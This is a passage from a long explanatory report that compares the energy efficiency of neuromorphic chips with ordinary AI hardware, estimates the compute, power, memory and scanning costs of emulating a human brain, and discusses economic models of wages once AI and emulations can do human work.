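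Scaling up also used more energy than Abreu and colleagues expected. From tests on one chip, they had estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token, including the energy used by the 23 chips that sit idle while one works. The 24-chip system used seven times as much, and they hope to bring its energy use down towards the estimate.

The same model used about 10 joules per token when writing on an H100, 24 times as much as on Loihi 2, because writing for one user leaves most of the large chip idle. The H100 can process text in parallel when reading, and it used 0.9 millijoules per token to read a 16,000-token text, compared with 3.7 on Loihi 2. Coding agents read far more than they write, so an advantage in writing alone would save them less energy than it appears to.

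### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip borrows from the brain mainly by keeping memory close to its processors, and it does not use spikes. Most of its 224 megabytes of memory is spread among 256 small processors. A model's connection strengths and working data stay on the chip, which saves the energy of fetching them from separate memory.

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran an IBM language model with 8 billion parameters on NorthPole chips for 28 users at once. The model took up 84 cards in six servers, which drew 10.0 kW and generated about 10,300 tokens per second, or 0.97 joules per token. DeBole and colleagues did not test an ordinary chip, but Luo and colleagues measured 0.92 joules per token on a server with two Nvidia chips running a model with more than three times as many parameters. The result therefore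 shows no clear energy saving, although the two tests differed in other ways. NorthPole was also very fast, giving each user a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, and IBM makes it with 12-nanometre technology, which is several generations old.

Idle equipment accounts for much of NorthPole's power use. Each server draws 615 W before its cards do anything, so the six together use 3.7 kW, more than a third of the total. The cards are also often idle. Each of the model's 40 layers runs on its own two cards, and a user's next token can't start until the previous one has passed through every layer, so with 28 users, only about a third of the cards can be busy at once while the model generates text.

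A smaller model avoids most of this waste. One with 3 billion parameters fits on 16 cards in a single server and generated 28,356 tokens per second while the cards drew 672 W. Including the server's idle power, it used about 0.05 joules per token, a twentieth as much as the larger model.

NorthPole's small memory also limits how much text it can work with. The 84 cards could hold 2,048 tokens for each of 28 users or 4,096 for each of 14, about 57,000 in total either way. That is less than half of what Vartziotis and colleagues' coding agent re-read in a typical call.

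To fit the model on the cards, DeBole and colleagues shortened its connection strengths to 4 bits, then retrained it on eight H100s for up to two weeks to recover the lost accuracy. The retrained model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original. The H100s would have used at most about 1,900 kWh, as much as the six servers use in eight days, so conversion adds little to the total energy use if the model then runs for months.

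### SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2 has 152 small general-purpose processors that simulate neurons in software. This makes it more flexible than Loihi 2, which has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and handle 1.8 billion synaptic events per second. It draws up to 2.2 W, and 0.24 W while its processors sleep. Even if it drew only 0.24 W while handling all those events, it would handle about 8 billion per joule. A brain with 10^14 synapses, each receiving a spike only once every ten seconds, would handle about 60 times as many per joule.

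SpiNNaker2 also runs ordinary neural networks. It reached 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about the same as NorthPole (2.70 trillion) and a Jetson (2.68 trillion), but it is this efficient only while the data fits in its 20 megabytes of memory. Scholze and colleagues also compared it with an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. On the smallest job, a single layer of a network, SpiNNaker2 used 0.064 millijoules and the A100 used 1.3, 21 times as much. On the largest, a matrix multiplication of the kind that language models rely on, SpiNNaker2 used 17 millijoules and the A100 used 4.2. SpiNNaker2 was also about 700 times slower, and it spent most of its time moving data to and from a separate memory chip.

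SpiNNaker2 did best with a network designed for it, a small language model in which a unit sends a signal only when its value passes a threshold. One run used 65 millijoules, 18 times less than the 1.19 joules on the A100, but took eight times as long. The A100 was handling one input at a time, which is inefficient. Luo and colleagues' server cut energy use by a factor of far more than 18 by handling many users at once, so doing the same on the A100 could remove SpiNNaker2's advantage.

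SpiNNaker2 can also train networks. In one test it used 31% of the energy per training step that an Nvidia gaming card used.

Scholze and colleagues also tested whether a lower voltage saves energy. They ran a gesture-recognition network with 7,859 neurons on the chip and gave it one second of video. At 0.5 volts the chip drew less power than at 0.8 volts but took three times as long, so it used 2.0 joules instead of 1.0. The most efficient method, at 0.74 joules, was to run each processor at low voltage and raise the voltage only when many spikes arrived.

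The software is less advanced than the chip. The gesture test covered only one second because the software could not yet store more spikes. The network recognised 92% of gestures. The original recognised 94%, but it processed whole gestures, which lasted about six seconds. The university in Dresden has a machine with 35,000 of the chips, but its engineers are still writing the software to run large programs across it.

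### Analog and low-voltage chips

Some newer chips copy the brain's analog signals or its low voltage. A memristor, for example, stores a number as its electrical resistance, so passing a current through it multiplies by that number without moving any data. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports on a chip that stores and computes in the same array and can model complex brain structures in real time. The comparison is with Nvidia's A100 and is for speed, so the energy saving could be larger or smaller. *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics* (Yu, 2026) describes what appears to be the same chip and suggests uses in brain-computer interfaces and the diagnosis of brain disease.

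The American company Extropic runs its Z1 chip at such a low voltage that its circuits flip at random, and averages many of their outputs to get a usable number. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports more than 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on models resembling transformers, the design behind current language models. Extropic built these models for its own chip and proposes running them partly on ordinary processors. The efficiency gain for the whole system would be smaller, because the ordinary processors would still use their usual energy.

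### Why the savings shrink

| Neuromorphic system | Task | Energy | Energy on an ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, 17 W | Writing text for one user, 370 million parameters | 0.41 J per token | 0.72 J on a Jetson, 400 million parameters |
| 84 NorthPole cards, 10 kW | Writing text for 28 users, 8 billion parameters | 0.97 J per token | 0.92 J on two Nvidia chips, 27 billion parameters |
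| One SpiNNaker2 chip, up to 2.2 W | One run of a small language model | 0.065 J | 1.19 J on an A100 |
| One SpiNNaker2 chip, 0.7 W | One large matrix multiplication | 0.017 J | 0.004 J on an A100 |

The largest savings come from small tasks. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that recognises emotions from brain-wave recordings in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard networks. This would greatly benefit a headset that runs all day on a battery. But brain-wave signals carry little data, so the task doesn't test whether the design could handle the memory traffic of a large model.

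Converting a large model into spikes can also reduce the energy saving. A spiking unit usually represents a number by sending spikes over a period of time, so greater precision takes more time and more spikes. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that in the part of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that relates words to one another, spikes would save 85% of the energy in the two smallest versions, 72% in the next and 65% in the largest. The estimates are for ordinary digital circuits, and the savings might be greater on a neuromorphic chip. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so a modern model would save less if the trend continued.

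Ordinary chips are also improving. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading hardware rises 40% a year, which compounds to about 7.5-fold in six years. At that rate, SpiNNaker2's 18-fold energy saving over a 2020 chip would shrink to about 2.4-fold over a 2026 chip. A new version of SpiNNaker2 would improve too, since the current one uses older 22-nanometre technology, but its makers don't have Nvidia's money to keep redesigning it.

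AI may come to use some of the brain's methods without neuromorphic chips. Many language models already use only part of their network for each token, and Scholze and colleagues see this as a move towards neuromorphic computing, and one that GPUs handle poorly. Zhou and colleagues expect skipping computation depending on the input to help ordinary networks more than spiking ones, which already do it.

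### Computers made of living neurons

Some companies grow living neurons on electrodes instead of building chips that imitate them. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a machine called the CL1, which keeps up to about 800,000 human neurons alive on a chip. At the brain's average of 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, the cells need less than 0.2 milliwatts. But the machine also has to keep them warm, supply nutrients and a controlled mixture of gases, and run the electronics that stimulate them and record their signals. Cortical Labs says a rack of 30 machines uses 850 to 1,000 W, or about 30 W each. A whole human brain uses less power than one of these machines and has about 100,000 times as many neurons. Larger cultures could spread the power used for life support over more cells, but nobody has yet shown that they can do the kind of work a language model does.

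### Who would gain

If neuromorphic hardware became much more energy-efficient, both trained AI and brain emulations would benefit, but emulations would probably gain more at first. The neurons they reproduce are silent 99.9% of the time, so a chip that computed only when neurons spiked could in principle avoid the thousandfold waste that Cannell estimated for graphics cards. Most trained models keep far more of their units active, so they would gain less until their designers made them sparser.

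Neuromorphic researchers already use simulation of PD14, a small circuit of the cortex, as a shared test. *Constructive community race* (2025) follows their attempts to simulate it faster and with less energy. For the first SpiNNaker, they measured the whole system at the wall socket, including power supplies and cooling fans, a stricter test than measuring the chips alone. The first SpiNNaker now runs the circuit at the speed of a living brain, and the researchers expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times more energy-efficient.

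Memory would still be a problem for emulations. Matching a human brain's synapse count would take about 780 Hala Points, together drawing 2 MW, though they could run faster than the brain.

AI companies buy far more chips than neuroscientists do, so manufacturers are likely to design commercial neuromorphic chips to run trained models, as IBM did with NorthPole. Developers can also redesign a trained model to suit the chip, whereas a brain emulation has to preserve the activity pattern of the brain it copies.

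## What it would cost to run an emulated human brain

Nobody has built a neuromorphic machine big enough to emulate a human brain, so estimates of what an emulation would cost to run assume ordinary AI chips. The estimated power ranges from under a kilowatt to more than the Sun's output, because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

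Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. For each level, they multiplied the number of things the computer has to track by the FLOP needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For example, tracking the average activity of groups of neurons involves 10^13 connections, each needing 1 FLOP per update and 100 updates per second, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s.

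The power column below converts their figures at the 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule that a Rubin data centre achieves in 16-bit arithmetic.

| What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 0.6 kW |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 0.6 MW |
| Electrical currents in each part of each cell | 10^22 | 10,000 | 6 GW |
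| Small molecules in each part of each cell | 10^25 | 1 million | 6 TW |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 10 million | 60 TW |
| Where the proteins are and how they combine | 10^30 | 1 billion | 6 × 10^17 W |
| Every molecule separately | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^30 W |

The estimate for emulating spikes looks too low, since its inputs (10^15 connections, 10 FLOP and 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10^19. The exact numbers hardly matter at more detailed levels of emulation, because tracking the small molecules in each cell would take nearly twice the world's electricity.

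Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, reports that the workshop leaned towards detailed electrical models. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves the question of how much detail is needed to experiments on small animals, but it effectively rules out the bottom row, simulating individual atoms. Such simulations cover a few microseconds at most, even on specialised hardware, while the channels in a neuron's membrane often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

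### Skipping the idle synapses

For its more detailed human case, the 2025 report chose something between the spiking and electrical rows of the table. Each neuron consists of five pieces, with Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the currents in each. Each synapse tires when spikes arrive in quick succession and recovers when they stop. The computer updates all of this 10,000 times a second. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the arithmetic is:

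neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 0.03 × 10^19 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it, so using simpler neurons would barely reduce it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the report's project lead, estimates that even a brain made of the simplest digital neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s.

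*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many chips an emulated brain would need. Its author did much of the arithmetic with the AI model Claude. The brain's connections are too sparse for an H100 to reach its advertised speed, as Cannell had argued against Byrnes. An H100 reaches 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on such sparse work with 32-bit numbers, so the detailed case needs about 209,000 H100s. That is twice as many as xAI's Colossus had when the 2025 report used it for comparison.

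Memory traffic would be an even bigger problem. Reading 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, 10,000 times a second, comes to 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the job would take 9 million of them, or 900,000 if arranging the data better cut the traffic tenfold.

Nearly all of this work is wasted, because if neurons fire about once a second, a given synapse receives a spike in only one of every 10,000 updates. Between spikes a synapse recovers along a predictable curve, so the computer can wait until the next spike and calculate the synapse's state in one step. This takes about 100 FLOP per spike, compared with 80,000 FLOP per second per synapse for constant updating. The synapses then need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s in total, and the neurons, which still need constant updating, account for about 95% of the arithmetic. After allowing for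 learning and for fetching scattered data, the memo estimates that the whole emulation needs 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. About 5,000 H100s could supply the middle of that range.

But an idle synapse still takes up computer memory. The 2025 report's models leave out long-term learning, so the emulated brain could not form lasting memories. Adding the data needed for learning doubles the storage per synapse to 32 bytes, or about 5 petabytes for the whole brain. Storing the numbers at lower precision reduces this to around 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

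The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as its central case. Only the top of the range has enough memory to store every synapse. The central case has 1.6 petabytes, which assumes that the emulation would work without more than half of its synapse data. Nobody has tested this on a brain simulation this detailed, so 20,000 chips is an optimistic estimate.

### Power, rent and what else the chips could do

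At 700 W each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 MW, about 700,000 times the brain's 20 W. The rest of the data centre raises the total to about 34 MW.

At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. At the average H100 rental price in October 2026, $2.74, it would cost about $55,000 an hour. Buying the chips in servers would cost $620 million at SemiAnalysis's price of $31,000 per chip.

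Electricity is still a small part of the bill, but it is no longer negligible. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 34 MW costs about $2,700 an hour, more than 20 times the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer. Byrnes's argument about cheap electricity concerned a machine that used a thousand times the brain's power, while this one uses more than a million times the brain's power.

According to the memo, a frontier AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If models grow until each copy needs 100 chips, the number falls to 200. The gap is widest for a single piece of work. A language model writes a 2,000-word document in about 3,000 tokens, which cost at most 9 cents at $30 per million tokens. An emulated person taking three hours to write it at normal speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

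The world could not run many emulations either. The memo puts the stock of AI chips at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 900 emulated people if the chips did nothing else. It forecasts 40 million by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000.

### Why an emulation could not think much faster than a person

An emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next. Each step can take at most 100 microseconds at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times.

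With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons. Calculating their currents for one time step takes about 1.5 billion FLOP, which an H100 can do in 11 microseconds using 16-bit numbers. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for handling synapses and passing spikes between chips. At ten times, each step has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even for calculating the currents. The memo therefore puts the limit at around five times human speed.

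Using more chips would put fewer neurons on each, but it would also raise the cost and the number of messages. At 100 times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Adding chips would not solve this problem, though larger steps or a faster network might.

Running at the limit would make an hour of thought cheaper. At human speed, simulating the neurons keeps the chips busy for only 11 of every 100 microseconds, and the chips cost the same to rent while idle. At five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000.

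### The simulations run so far

These speeds are calculations, and real simulations of human-scale networks have been far slower. In 2021, Japanese researchers simulated the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. Their model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 processors of the K computer.

Researchers at Fudan University in China then simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. The work was published in 2024 and first described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. At the higher firing rate, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate, according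 to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

The chips spent most of that time waiting for one another's messages, even though the researchers had halved the heaviest traffic between chips by choosing which neurons to put on each. To match the memo's central case, an emulation would have to run at least 65 times faster than this simulation, with more than three times as many synapses and far more detailed neurons, on only 1.4 times as many chips. The H100s have five times the memory of the Fudan machine's chips, and a real brain's lower firing rate would also help, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

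The Fudan model was also much simpler than a brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes its software, in which each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total and fires at a threshold. The wiring came from scans of the brain of Jianfeng Feng, who led the project, but the scans showed only which regions connect, so the connections between individual neurons were guesses. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain.

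The researchers adjusted the model to match its predicted brain-scanner signals to Feng's real ones, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. A scanner signal averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more, so a good match is only weak evidence that any single neuron behaves correctly.

Of two later runs, the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had far more detailed neurons but only 10 million of them, while CerebroSim kept the neurons simple and had twice as many synapses as the Fudan model.

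None of these simulations behaves like a person or a mouse. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but simulated worms still crawl badly. The main obstacle is a lack of data on what each neuron does, which faster computers would not fix. The best recordings of the worm capture only half of its neurons at once.

### The one-off cost of scanning

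Emulating a particular person also requires a map of that person's synapses, and every method that can image them destroys the brain. Technicians would have to preserve the tissue, cut it up and image it at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Software would then trace each neuron from one image to the next.

Electron microscopes can do this now, but slowly. By the memo's estimate, 20 of them would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Schons gets a similar figure by scaling up from the mouse, and expects each additional brain to cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already be paid for.

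Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. It soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. At the speed of the best published method, imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Faster light microscopes exist, but nobody has yet combined them with enough swelling to resolve every synapse. The memo estimates that this combination would reduce the work to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion.

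Checking the result could cost more than the imaging. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at the $10 an hour that outsourced checkers earn. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, reportedly makes checking 84 times faster, which would cut the cost to about $36 billion. Schons and many others in the field expect software to take over nearly all of this work within years.

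The cost of a scan is spread over all the hours that all copies of the emulation run. A $4 billion scan costs as much as the rent for running one copy for 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A $100 billion scan costs as much as the rent for running one copy for 285 years.

Researchers would also have to find the rules by which synapses change with experience, by stimulating neurons grown in dishes and measuring the results. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost $100 million and that 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but leaves open which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. The rules are probably similar in everyone, so the field might have to pay for this work only once.

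Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says the cost could be off by a factor of ten and the date by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human brain rather than a copy of a particular person's.

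### How far the running cost could fall

In 2014, Sandberg suggested that emulations would start to compete with people once $1 million could buy enough computing to run one. The central case costs $620 million, about 600 times that threshold.

In his model, the initial price of an emulation depends on which requirement is met last. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, varying the detail required, the budget, and the progress of chips, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware came last in 56% of them, and the first emulation then cost between a million and a billion dollars. Neuroscience came last in another 35%, and by then chips had often improved so much that thousands of emulations could run from the first day. Most of his emulations used far more energy than a living brain, and some needed more electricity than the world produces. As he acknowledges, the percentages mostly reflect his own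 guesses.

The easiest way to save memory would be to delete weak synapses. Synapses vary greatly in strength, and the memo suggests that an emulation might drop the weakest 50% to 90%. Deleting 90% would cut the 3.5 petabytes to 0.35, which would fit on about 4,400 H100s. The emulation would still need about 5,000 chips for its arithmetic, so memory would no longer determine its size. At 5,000 chips it would draw 3.5 MW and cost $10,000 an hour, with almost no spare capacity to run faster than a person. Deleted synapses also can't grow stronger later, so the emulation might think normally for a few minutes but lose some of its ability to learn.

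Newer chips help mainly because they have more memory. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them could store the central case's 1.6 petabytes. Their data centre would draw 14 MW, compared with 34 MW for the H100s. However, memory capacity has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, is about 42,000 times as fast as the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but has 540 times as much memory.

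Neuromorphic machines could save more energy because they are designed to skip idle synapses. Enough Hala Points to hold 170 trillion synapses would draw about 3.5 MW, a quarter of what the 20,000 H100s use. But according to the 2025 report, detailed neurons are hard to run this way because the currents in a Hodgkin-Huxley model change continuously, not only when a spike arrives.

### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

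A much larger saving might come from distillation, which means training a small neural network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 600 times less than the arithmetic in the memo's central case, which suggests that much of an emulation's computation is unnecessary for thinking, though training might not be able to find the smaller version.

Success would depend on the network's training data. If engineers could train the network to imitate the brain one region at a time, matching the spikes that each region sends out, even a short run of the emulation would supply an enormous amount of data, many orders of magnitude more than they would get from only what the emulated person said and did.

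The memo's guess is that a network could learn fairly cheaply to reproduce a few seconds of someone's behaviour. It expresses much less confidence about learning how memories and beliefs change over months or years. Capturing those changes might require running the full emulation for years to produce training examples. Each emulated year would cost $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. The memo also describes putting a person through those years for training data as a serious moral concern.

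The imitation would also copy the emulation's errors. Drugs that act on synapses can change a person's mood and memory, and lack of sleep disrupts learning, so slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could slowly turn the emulated person into someone else. Researchers might not notice the change in a test that lasted only minutes.

A network that imitated only behaviour would also lack some of the person's memories. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either recall the event or find no memory of it. A distilled network trained on the spikes of each brain region might keep such memories, but one trained on conversations would have only those that came up.

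## Whether people, biological or emulated, could compete with AI for work

At current rents, an emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, which no employer would pay for ordinary work. But the economist Robin Hanson argued in the magazine Extropy (1994) that emulations would one day take over most jobs, and he later expanded the argument into a book. He expected emulations to become cheap before anyone built another kind of AI that could do everything people can.

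### Hanson's emulated workers

Hanson compared emulation to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which requires knowing the programming language but not how the program works. Likewise, researchers who knew how each type of neuron and synapse behaves could copy a brain into a computer without knowing how the brain thinks.

An emulated worker is software, so the number of trained workers could grow as fast as factories made hardware. Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to pay for its hardware and still find life worth living. The copy can borrow the money for the hardware and repay it from its wages. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, they keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest wage any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, although there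 are more lawyers than before.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once emulations of about 1,000 people competed for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all biological people would then have to retire. Emulations are so similar to people that if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all of them.

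The hardware he imagined was far more efficient than anything engineers can build today. In the Extropy essay, he assumed that emulating a brain takes 10^15 instructions per second and that a nanomechanical computer could run the emulation at 260 times human speed on 16 W. That is 1.6 × 10^16 instructions per joule, over a thousand times the 4-bit efficiency of a Rubin data centre.

Hanson's argument also depends on emulations arriving before human-level AI. He wrote in 1994 that the era of emulations would end once human-level AI ran on hardware at a competitive cost, and in 2016 he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. But trained AI already does much skilled work and emulations are probably decades away, so competitive human-level AI may arrive before them. Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written for Epoch AI,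 that emulations will come first. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance in Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*.

### Cannell's parity condition

Jacob Cannell has described what emulations would need in order to compete. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that hosted his talk on the subject, he calls it the Economic Parity Challenge. The total cost of emulation must be no higher than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people do. He counts the costs of scanning, imaging and running a brain, and compares the cost of imaging with that of training an AI. For each hour of equally good work, the condition is:

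emulation's scanning cost ÷ hours worked + rent per hour ≤ AI's training cost ÷ hours worked + rent per hour

Chip rent alone is enough to make a brain emulation uncompetitive with AI today. At $2 per chip per hour, a frontier model costs $16 to $32 an hour to run, compared with $40,000 for the emulation. Even if scanning a brain were free and developing the AI had cost $10 billion, the emulation would be cheaper only if all copies of the AI together worked less than about 250,000 hours, a total that 10,000 copies would pass in 25 hours.

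Cheaper chips would not close the cost gap between emulations and AI, because they would lower the rent for both by the same factor. Emulations would have to need less computation relative to AI. If distillation could produce a network that imitated the emulated person with 10^15 FLOP/s, it would need about one H100. But engineers could use the same method to shrink other AI systems, without having to preserve anyone's memories or pay for a scan. Emulations could still reach parity if AI stopped short of human ability in some large group of jobs while brain science kept advancing, but little in AI's recent record suggests this will happen.

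Cannell's other motive for emulation is survival after death, which does not require parity with AI. An emulated person with enough savings to rent hardware would not need to earn a living. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, a person who fit on one H100 would need about $24,000 a year.

### Restrepo's model of wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, has worked out what would happen to the pay of biological people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute grows without limit. For each kind of work:

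X = L + Q ÷ α

X is the amount of work done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute that replaces one person. If AI needs 10 chips to replace one translator, three translators and 20 chips do the work of five.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. His suggested bottlenecks include energy production, science and logistics, while the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. The number of people is limited, so they can't keep a bottleneck growing by themselves, and AI eventually does part of the work in every one. After that, people and compute simply add together:

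Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is total output, A is the output from one unit of compute, and H is the sum of all workers' compute-equivalent units (CEU). A worker's CEU is the compute that AI would need to replace that worker at the task where replacement takes the most compute. (Supplementary work that only people do adds a further term.) In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output:

wage = A × CEU

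A worker's wage equals the value of what the compute they save could produce elsewhere. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than this, because otherwise companies would automate those jobs.

The same formula limits what an emulated worker can earn. Running an emulation is one way to do a person's work by computer, so the minimum compute needed to replace that person can't be more than the emulation uses. Emulated workers can therefore earn at most what their hardware costs, which is close to Hanson's subsistence wage. Once a trained AI can do the job with less compute, they can't earn enough to pay for their hardware.

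As compute grows, labour's share of income shrinks:

labour's share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

Restrepo values each person at 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. At the lower figure, the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers are equivalent to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about 90 times the compute of the 40 million H100s forecast for the end of 2026. Under the formula, labour's share could then be as high as 99%. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI recently measured, chips would overtake the workforce in about 5 years at 10^15 FLOP/s per worker and in about 12 years at 10^18. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 FLOP/s, which would reduce labour's share to almost nothing.

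### Pricing a worker's compute

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and costs $2.74 an hour. At that price, a worker whom AI could replace with 10^15 FLOP/s would earn $2.74 an hour, and one who took 10^18 FLOP/s to replace would earn $2,740. The cost of current agents suggests a wage near the low end of that range. On tasks they can complete, agents cost about 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 to replace an hour of work by an engineer paid $120 an hour, not counting the cost of checking the work.

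Better chips and software would lower these wages. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that between 2014 and 2023 hardware became 45 times more efficient and the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient. That averages about 1.5-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms. The table shows how the implied wage would change if rents and the compute needed for each job fell at those rates.

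| | Worker worth 10^15 FLOP/s | Worker worth 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $2.74 an hour | $2,740 an hour |
| After 5 years, better chips only | $0.33 | $330 |
| After 5 years, better chips and software | $0.001 | $1.28 |
| After 10 years, better chips only | $0.04 | $40 |

The software rows are the least certain, since the measured gains were in training models, not running them. Rents have also risen lately instead of falling. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price for a group of chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

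If rents fell at the chips' long-run rate, the cost of an emulated person would drop from $40,000 an hour to an engineer's $120 in about 14 years. Emulations might then undercut biological engineers while still costing over a thousand times as much as AI.

A wage of a few cents would not necessarily mean poverty, because in Restrepo's model prices fall too. If compute makes nearly everything, nearly everything gets cheaper as compute does, and the amount an hour's work can buy levels off above zero. He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no AI. If a few workers could raise total output by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they would have produced before it existed, they would already have done so in a competitive economy. They must therefore be adding at least as much where they are.

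### Objections to the model

Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would benefit. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated, so further automation could lower wages even if automation as a whole raised them. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the tasks that needed the most expertise. They add that the owners of AI companies could become politically powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

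They also object that rare earth minerals, land and energy, as well as labour and compute, could limit output unless AI finds substitutes. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with everyone else for such resources. He replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, but that would not help a worker who owns no land.

The assumption that compute will keep growing is also questionable. Ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by 4% a year in 2015–2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same limits. They cite a study estimating that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, it would still be worth employing people for decades in jobs that computer vision could already do. The study is weaker evidence about office work, where the cost of a given level of AI ability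 has been falling five- to tenfold a year.

Slower growth in compute would give workers more time. Restrepo finds that when compute limits automation, wages change gradually and people move to other tasks. When algorithms are the limit, the compute is already available, and a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only that worker's skill could do.

### Comparative advantage while compute is scarce

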